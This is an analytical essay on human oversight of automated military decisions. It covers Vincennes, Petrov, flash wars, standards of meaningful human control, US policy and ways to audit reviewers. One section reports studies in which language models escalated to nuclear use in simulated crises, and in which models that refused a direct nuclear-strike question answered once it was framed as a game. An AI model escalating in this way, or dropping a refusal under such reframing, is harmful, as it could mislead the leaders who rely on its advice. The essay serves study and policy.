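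The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain William Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. During that time his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns jammed, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. His crew had also picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft near the airfield, and mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, an officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. But it was climbing, and according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

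The investigation could not explain the report of a descent. Cox (2018) gives a plausible reason in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history. The crew had been following the airliner as track number 4474. The computer then merged the track with another ship's, numbered 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer was true but described the wrong aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a study at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined the same explanation. If it is right, the accident was not purely human error, because the software had reassigned a track number during the engagement.

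The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because radar showed it climbing steadily and he found no sign of a fighter's radar. Cox writes that the captain did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced equipment, had a better picture. Cognitive authority therefore did harm here too, because deference to a superior system kept a correct human judgement from reaching the *Vincennes*.

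Several people were already reviewing the contact, so more human review is not the obvious remedy. A machine could instead have provided a check on the humans. Crowe suggested that the ship's large display should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Rogers could then have compared the spoken report with the radar data at a glance, which would have added almost nothing to *q*.

Some of the time pressure was also avoidable. Crowe concluded that, given what Rogers believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". But Rogers had earlier taken the ship towards the gunboats and into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after his helicopter reported being under fire. Crowe also noted that operating close to an airfield reduces the advantage of Aegis's long-range radar. A commander's choice of where to place a ship therefore partly determines how long its crew has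 to decide.

### When a force chooses its own pace

An armed force that attacks fixed targets from a list prepared in advance sets its own pace, and waiting an extra hour usually loses very little. In this case, shown in the fourth row of the table, careful review is worthwhile even if the harm of a wrong strike only slightly exceeds the benefit of a correct one.

The school at Minab was a fixed target, and its entry in the target files was years out of date. Reviewing each of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the war for half an hour would have taken 500 hours, which three or four analysts could have done in the month before the war. Review would have helped only if the analysts had looked at recent satellite images instead of rereading the same file, but they would have had time to do so.

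Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that the speed and volume that make automated targeting valuable also weaken oversight and let errors spread. It says it is unclear whether analysts in the war against Iran had the capacity to assess the software's recommendations. If they did not, the coalition could have added analysts or struck fewer targets each day.

Speed can have a military purpose even when the attacker chooses the pace. Striking many air-defence sites at once may save pilots who would otherwise face the remaining sites, and enemy leaders may scatter after the first explosion. These are reasons to strike quickly once the war begins, but much weaker reasons to review targets quickly beforehand.

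Many decisions are less urgent than intercepting an incoming missile but more urgent than striking a building. A launcher parked under trees will eventually leave, but if its expected dwell time is 40 minutes, a ten-minute review probably loses few launchers. Staff who treat every such target as if it might leave in the next minute give up the review without gaining much.

### Pressure to match a faster rival

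Commanders may want to keep human review but fear that their opponent will not. Oktenli argues that slowing machines to human speed "simply concedes the tempo advantage to an adversary who will not". A small game with invented payoffs illustrates this reasoning. Each side either keeps human review or delegates the decision to machines, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to "us".

| | Rival keeps review | Rival delegates |
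|---|---|---|
| We keep review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We delegate | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and receive a payoff of 2, although each would have received 3 if both had kept human review.

The conclusion depends on the payoff of 4, which assumes that the faster side gains a lot. Suppose that delegating while the rival keeps review is worth only 2, because accidents cancel most of the advantage. Keeping review is then the best reply to a rival who keeps it, and each side delegates only if it expects the other to. Decision speed often does not limit a force, as in the air campaign against Iran, so the payoff of 2 probably fits many decisions better. The payoff of 4 fits missile defence and perhaps cyber defence, where a faster attacker leaves the defender less time to respond.

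In the second version, trust matters but is hard to establish. A state can count a rival's missiles from space but cannot see whether the rival's software requires human approval before it acts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

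Governments already feel pressure to adopt AI quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", though the memorandum keeps commanders accountable. An army could buy a planning tool in a month and still give its officers a day to review each plan, so adopting software quickly does not require letting it decide quickly. But if the army adopts the tool before anyone has measured how often reviewers catch its mistakes, it cannot know how many more mistakes would get through if it shortened the review.

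### Flash wars

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how automated self-defence could start a war that no leader chose. Autonomous aircraft or submarines from two countries might respond to each other in ways that escalate, or one country's software might respond automatically to a cyberattack. Paul Scharre has called the fastest version of this a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" of financial markets.

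In the best-known crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 9 per cent of its value, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. US regulators found that one trader had used a program to sell a very large number of futures contracts at a rate tied to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The futures exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

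The feedback caused the fall, and the speed left people little chance to interrupt it. The same distinction applies to weapons. If each side answers every shot with 1.5 shots on average, one shot becomes about 58 after ten exchanges. Leaders have ten hours to telephone one another if people make the decisions and each exchange takes an hour, but only ten seconds if machines make them in a second each. But if each side answers with half as many shots as it received, the shooting dies out at any speed. A force can therefore reduce the danger by limiting how strongly its machines may respond, even when it can't slow them down.

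War differs from markets in two ways that make it look worse. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some trades afterwards, but no authority can halt two armies, and deaths are irreversible. War looks safer in another respect, because drones need time to fly and launchers to reload, so most fighting cannot escalate within seconds. Cyber operations come closest to the speed of a market.

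### Petrov and the value of a pause

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

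Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But his case does show how a pause can allow more evidence to arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so there was time for a different kind of sensor to confirm or contradict the satellites. Software that retaliated as soon as the satellites reported a launch would have acted before that evidence existed.

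Rogers, like Petrov, had misleading information and a few minutes to decide, yet he reached the opposite decision. US intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, so Rogers expected one, whereas Petrov thought that an attack with five missiles made little sense. Rogers also had to act before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, and no independent report reached him in time. Petrov's judgement was valuable largely because he had grounds for doubt and could wait for more evidence. Human oversight would lose most of that value if the person in charge had neither.

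A pause also gives leaders time to consider whether they want the war at all, a question that no target-identification software addresses. They can use the time badly, and an enemy may use it to strike again. But once both sides have delegated their responses to machines, neither leader can create a pause alone.

### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons, but software could still influence the advice leaders receive. Researchers have therefore tested language models in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which all five models escalated, though peaceful actions were more common.

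In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

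At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained without one and lost all its games against the other models, but with one it won 75 per cent and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents this as one of the most policy-relevant findings. A deadline in the game meant that the side behind on the last turn would lose for good, not that the model had less time to compute its answer. The result is therefore evidence about last chances,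 which also tempt human leaders to gamble, rather than about haste. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

The simulation's design gives strong reasons not to read the numbers as forecasts. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The simulation also included random accidents, which replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate and that they caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In both of those wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

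According to the critique, even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or anything more severe in at most 11 per cent of its actions. This is compatible with the figure of 95 per cent because an average game contained about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one. The share of games with a nuclear attack therefore depends as much on the length of the games as on the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons.

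Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models and not about how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because the writing on nuclear strategy in their training data is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Their objection is a good reason not to use the games to predict human wars. It matters less to an army that wants to know how a model would behave as an adviser, although a model may advise differently when it is not trying to win a game.

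A different format gave very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. The benchmark had no opponent, no territory to win and no sequence of turns, which probably explains much of the difference. It also had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than experts.

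The wording of a scenario also affects how models respond. In a scenario about Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), framing the situation around coercion raised the escalation rate across eight models from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested engaged with the same decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will show restraint in another.

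These studies are useful to a commander mainly because they show how unstable the models' answers are. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once and acts on the reply would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The studies do not establish how likely an AI-advised government would be to start a nuclear war.

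Asking a model the same question five times takes little longer than asking once, so this check also hardly slows the decision. It exposes unstable advice but not a bias that appears in every run. In the crisis scenarios, for example, Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

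## What counts as sufficient human control

A commander who approves every strike may still have too little time or information to judge any of them. Governments, campaigners and scholars have proposed several standards for sufficient human control, which differ on what a person must do and know, and when the person must act. The circling weapon, which the brigade commander has permitted to attack missile launchers in the woodland near the village for forty minutes, would meet only some of these standards.

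### Four standards for one attack

Directive 3000.09 requires American weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that no single level suits every situation, and that people need a broader part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon rather than manual control of it. A commander could therefore exercise all the required judgment before launch. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive's phrase has never had a clear definition.

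The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Involvement may mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. The policy permits much the same practices as the American wording. But "involvement" is arguably weaker than "judgment", since a person can be involved by pressing a key without judging anything.

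The British campaign group Article 36 popularised a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control", in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said it requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the weapon and the situation, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. A weapon meant for launchers that dives on a farmer's lorry fails the tracking condition even if an officer pressed the key, because the reason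 for attacking launchers does not apply to the lorry.

Kate Devitt proposed "meaningful human command" in a 2023 chapter of that name. She asks whether people can authorise a machine's actions outside real time, when events move too fast for human attention or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients write down which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. While there is still time to think, a commander would write a similar "advance control directive" setting out what a machine may do.

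| Standard | What a person must do | When | What she must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | Judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon | Mostly before launch | No fixed minimum |
| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) | Supervise the weapon or set its limits | Before or during the attack | Depends on the context |
| Meaningful human control | Make an informed decision and be able to intervene | Before and during the attack | How the weapon works, what the target is and who is nearby |
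| Meaningful human command | Write down the aim, the limits and the conditions for stopping | Before launch | How the weapon will apply those instructions |

Suppose the circling weapon loses its radio link after ten minutes, and a timber lorry then stops under the trees. The attack could still meet the American standard if the weapon had passed its tests and the commander had considered that the link might fail. It could also meet the British standard because she set the limits, although the village 300 metres away is a good reason to require live supervision. It would probably fail the meaningful human control test, since she does not know about the lorry and cannot intervene. Under Devitt's approach, the result depends on the commander's written instructions. An instruction to leave the area after one minute without contact would have protected the driver, but a description of a launcher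 alone might not have.

The standards also differ when a machine only advises. Suppose an officer approves a recommended target after 20 seconds, without seeing the evidence. The American directive covers weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to software that only recommends targets. The officer is "involved", as the British wording requires, but she does not have meaningful control because she lacks the information to make her own decision.

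### Limits set in advance

The limits in Devitt's approach change what a weapon is likely to do, so they do more than excuse absent commanders. Suppose nine timber lorries an hour pass through the woodland, and the weapon has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a launcher. If the mistakes are independent, the risk of at least one is about 11 per cent over forty minutes (1 − 0.98⁶) and about 66 per cent over six hours (1 − 0.98⁵⁴). A commander who shortens the permission therefore controls the weapon in a real sense, even if she never sees its camera feed.

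But the medical analogy has two weaknesses. First, patients make directives about their own bodies, whereas the commander's directive endangers villagers who never agreed to it. Second, a doctor interprets a patient's directive in light of what has happened since it was written. The weapon has to apply the commander's directive without a person to interpret it, and the directive may not cover a ceasefire that nobody expected when she wrote it.

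These weaknesses matter more when a commander has time for other forms of control. She may have no better option than setting limits on the response to a missile that will arrive in 80 seconds. If a launcher will probably stay under the trees for 40 minutes, she can also watch the camera feed, so an army should have to explain why it relied on limits alone.

### Whether people can exercise control, and whether they need to

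The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that putting a person in charge can solve the problem. In a 2021 article on meaningful human control, she argues that control over killing must include moral control, and that AI weapons weaken the human capacity for it because operators work at the machine's speed and see people through categories the machine supplies. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Schwarz and Neil Renic add that autonomous weapons encourage systematic killing, which treats its victims as objects and diminishes the moral agency of those who carry it out.

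The Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender support this, especially that of the officer who found the work easier because the machine "did it coldly". The West Point cadets often rejected a machine's advice, but a short test cannot show whether they would still do so after months of routine. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 could produce better evidence. According to Liang, one section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the "retention of essential warfighter skills". This assessment would not measure moral judgement.

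The remedy depends largely on what erodes people's judgement. If working with such software weakens it under any conditions, adding reviewers will not help, and Schwarz's argument favours keeping the software away from decisions to kill. If the main cause is a quota of targets and a 20-second review, an army can change both. The officers in the Lavender accounts had both the software and the workload, so their accounts don't separate the two causes.

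In a 2023 taxonomy of autonomous weapons, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that these systems share too few morally relevant features for anyone to judge them as a class. The argument has to be about a particular weapon, its abilities, and where and why it is used. This gives reason to doubt that one standard of control could fit all autonomous weapons. For example, a naval gun firing at missiles over open sea may need much less supervision than a drone near a village.

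Some question whether meaningful human control is necessary at all. Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight, yet the law of war permits artillery when the people firing it can judge in advance what it is likely to hit. On this view, control is a means of sparing civilians and achieving the mission, and a weapon that reliably did both without it would be acceptable. People who believe that only humans should decide to kill reject this. In the brigade's case, the commander needs control on either view, because nobody has shown that a weapon can reliably tell launchers from lorries under wet trees.

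### Building control into the machine

A third approach focuses more on the system's design than on the person's state of mind. A person should be able to contest the machine's output, trace it back to its evidence, and interrupt the action that follows. The Senate committee's draft is the most detailed official attempt at this in the United States. In Liang's summary, the draft would require systems to allow supervision, include ways to intervene or end an action, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of target-selection data and logic.

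In the brigade example, the fail-safe might make the circling weapon climb away when it loses contact. The records would let an investigator find out why the weapon classified a lorry as a launcher. These requirements are clearly better than the phrase "appropriate levels", because an engineer can test whether a weapon meets them.

The list helps more with tracing and interrupting than with contesting. A record of the program's logic helps an inquiry after the strike, but the officer needs contrary evidence beforehand to contest it. Monitoring data may show her that the weapon has fuel and a working camera, but not that timber lorries have used the wood all morning. The draft also depends on testing. It would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding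 by two-thirds.

### The responsibility gap

Control also matters because people want someone to answer for a wrongful death. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which a learning machine behaves in ways that its makers and users cannot predict. The best-known argument about weapons comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, it runs as follows:

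1. Killing in war is permissible only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths.
2. We cannot justly hold a weapon's makers or its commander responsible for a target that the weapon chose and that they could not have predicted.
3. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because nobody can punish a machine.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

The opening premise is easier to defend in a more modest form, which says that an armed force must not arrange its decisions so that wrongful deaths regularly have nobody to answer for them. The strict form is appealing because it expresses respect for the people whom a war kills, but it would condemn much ordinary warfare. A shell with a hidden manufacturing fault may kill a farmer even though the factory, the gun crew and the commander all took proper care. Most people would call that a terrible accident and would not conclude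 that using artillery is always wrong.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which confuses predicting a particular mistake with predicting the risk of one. The brigade commander cannot know which lorry the weapon will mistake for a launcher. But if tests have shown a 2 per cent error rate, she can know that six passing lorries create an 11 per cent risk of at least one mistake, and we can fairly ask her why she accepted that risk so close to a village. Wood's taxonomy reaches a similar result. When he considers specific weapons rather than autonomous weapons in general, he finds a clear place to locate responsibility for nearly all the systems he examines.

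The argument that nobody is responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon is stronger when nobody could have known the risk. If a weapon changed its own targeting criteria after launch, the commander could have learned little from tests done the month before. The same is true if a trained model is used in conditions unlike any in its tests. Even then, somebody decided to field a weapon without knowing how it would behave, and that decision may have been reckless. If a supplier hid poor test results, the supplier should answer for the death.

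Sparrow is right that nobody can punish a weapon, but this matters only if the second premise is also true. Criminal liability is a harder problem than moral responsibility. War crimes usually require intent and knowledge, or at least recklessness in some legal systems, so a court might acquit everyone after a chain of small, careless mistakes. Command responsibility does not fit easily either, because it makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, and a drone cannot commit a crime. Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states be liable for "war torts", which would let victims seek compensation for serious violations without proving that an individual was guilty.

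Officials usually reply that commanders remain answerable. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires commanders and heads of agencies to "remain responsible and accountable" as AI develops, although the sentence is directly about civil liberties and constitutional protections. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control, a definition that excludes machines.

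In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz welcomes this emphasis on keeping humans responsible as the right way to govern military AI. But he doubts whether the Trump administration will respect the institutions that would have to enforce the rule.

Naming a commander as the person responsible closes the gap in accountability but does not give her control. If she had 20 seconds to decide, no evidence and a superior who expected her to approve, punishing her would mostly protect the people who designed that arrangement. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An army that wants to hold commanders responsible therefore has a reason to give them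 time, evidence and the power to refuse.

### American rules in December 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text, with its "appropriate levels of human judgment", is still the public standard. Congress may learn of a change before the public, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

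The memorandum indicates some of what a revised directive would have to contain. The revision must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. AI must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. The circling weapon would no longer be controllable when its radio link failed, unless its makers had built in some correction that needs no link. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so a revised directive could satisfy it without that phrase. The Pentagon may still keep the phrase, since Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in the policy as a whole.

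Congress has meanwhile been working on its own rules. Several senators introduced bills in June. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own provisions, which largely follow a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, into the annual defence authorisation bill. The provisions would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But Liang notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

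The House committee's version, which the House Armed Services Committee lists as Section 1513, is less detailed than the Senate's. It would tell the Pentagon to update its policy while considering many of the same issues. The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had produced from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. Congress had not yet passed that text, so none of these provisions was law at that point. The Senate provisions described here come from the June draft, and negotiators may have changed or removed them.

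Parts of the negotiated text encourage autonomy. The version for the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels and another on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. A year earlier, Congress had also addressed waivers for autonomous weapons, in a provision that LawAI, a legal research institute, lists among the notable parts of the 2026 act. The Pentagon's directive lets the deputy defense secretary waive the senior review of a weapon in cases of urgent military need.

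The best-known Senate provision would prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

The ban would keep the formal decision with humans, which few people oppose. It would not cover a warning system that wrongly reports five missiles, or a model that recommends the president strike before it is too late. Stanislav Petrov's superiors would have complied with the American rule even if they had believed the satellite warning and ordered a launch themselves. A law could reduce this danger by requiring a second warning from a different kind of sensor, or time to get one.

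### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most public argument about fully autonomous weapons in 2026 was over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, and the company refused to drop either limit. The Pentagon responded with an ultimatum in late February and later designated the company a supply-chain risk. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the ultimatum.

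Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. NSPM-11 adds a practical concern that a company might disable or alter a system troops depend on.

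These positions are partly compatible. The Pentagon can be right that a company should not control whether weapons can be used in wartime, and Anthropic can also be right that its model should not select targets. A general who shared Amodei's view of the model could decline to use it that way. The disagreement was so hard to settle because "lawful" leaves much undecided. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the directive that restricts them is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, concludes that the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress may set the limits, though he favours Congress.

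The Pentagon and Anthropic were still in a legal battle when Nguyen and Horowitz wrote in June. By then, NSPM-11 had largely made the Pentagon's position government policy. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Whatever the courts decide about the supply-chain designation, another company would now have difficulty getting limits like Anthropic's.

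The disputed use of Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, also mattered less in practice than its existing use. During the dispute, Claude was already helping intelligence officers in the war against Iran. A ban on fully autonomous weapons did not apply to this work because it was decision support. Neither side's contract wording would have established whether those officers had time to check what the software showed them.

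### The UN talks

International talks have made more progress on what an autonomous weapon is than on how much human control is enough. The group of government experts that agreed a characterisation of these weapons on 4 September works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including the United States and Russia, can block a binding rule. The agreed characterisation is still far from the legally binding treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for by 2026.

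Drafts in 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines words from the American, British and campaigners' standards. This wording helps negotiators agree, but each government can still interpret it differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long asked for more concrete requirements. For autonomous weapons it would not ban, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wants a human supervisor who can intervene in time.

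In the brigade's case, the Red Cross proposal would require both the limits that Devitt's approach emphasises and the chance to intervene needed for meaningful human control. An inspector could check most of these requirements from the mission order, but nobody could check a "context-appropriate" standard that way.

### Signs of real oversight

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to give people control over AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it. The evidence from Gaza and Minab makes that concern reasonable, but it doesn't show that every approval is meaningless. An army can find out which approvals are meaningless by collecting the right data.

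**Time per decision** is the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread, because others may have checked a target before it reaches the commander. The useful figure is the total time that people spent on independent checks. Reviewers who are exercising judgment should also take longer over a vehicle under trees than over a launcher on an open road. If both take 20 seconds, the reviewer is probably following a routine.

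**Rejection rates** need more careful interpretation. In the earlier model, a reviewer rejects a share of recommendations equal to *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, the wrong ones she catches plus the correct ones she refuses by mistake. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the careful reviewer, who catches half of the wrong ones and refuses 5 per cent of the correct ones, would reject 9.5 per cent. She would have less than a 1 per cent chance of approving 50 in a row, so a run that long without a rejection suggests inadequate review unless the software is wrong far less often. But an officer who rejected the same share at random would catch only about 9.5 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

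An army can tell careful review from nominal review by planting errors. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays their screeners examine. A headquarters could do the same in exercises, or in live work if a safeguard stopped any planted target from reaching a weapon. Suppose it plants 20 wrong targets and passes reviewers who catch at least six. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would fail this test about 2 per cent of the time, and one who catches a tenth would pass it about 1 per cent of the time. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to tell the two apart, provided that reviewers cannot recognise them as tests.

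**Access to evidence** means that the reviewer should be able to open the original image, see its date and consult a source that the same software did not process. A confidence score alone is not enough. Logs can show whether she checked this evidence. A reviewer who saw only the target file on the school at Minab would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

**The power to stop** depends on timing and on what happens if nobody acts. Suppose the circling weapon's dive lasts 30 seconds. The picture reaches the commander after 5 seconds, she needs 20 to recognise a lorry, and her order takes another 10 to reach the weapon. She is formally on the loop, but her order arrives 5 seconds too late. Timing an exercise would reveal this. It would be harder to find out whether officers feel free to use the power. If nobody in a headquarters has ever stopped an attack, or those who did lost their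 posts, an inspector can learn very little from seeing a stop button on the screen.

The incident repository and target-selection records proposed in the Senate committee's draft would provide some of this information. But as Liang describes it, the draft does not require armed forces to record how often reviewers disagreed with the software or how often they were right to do so.
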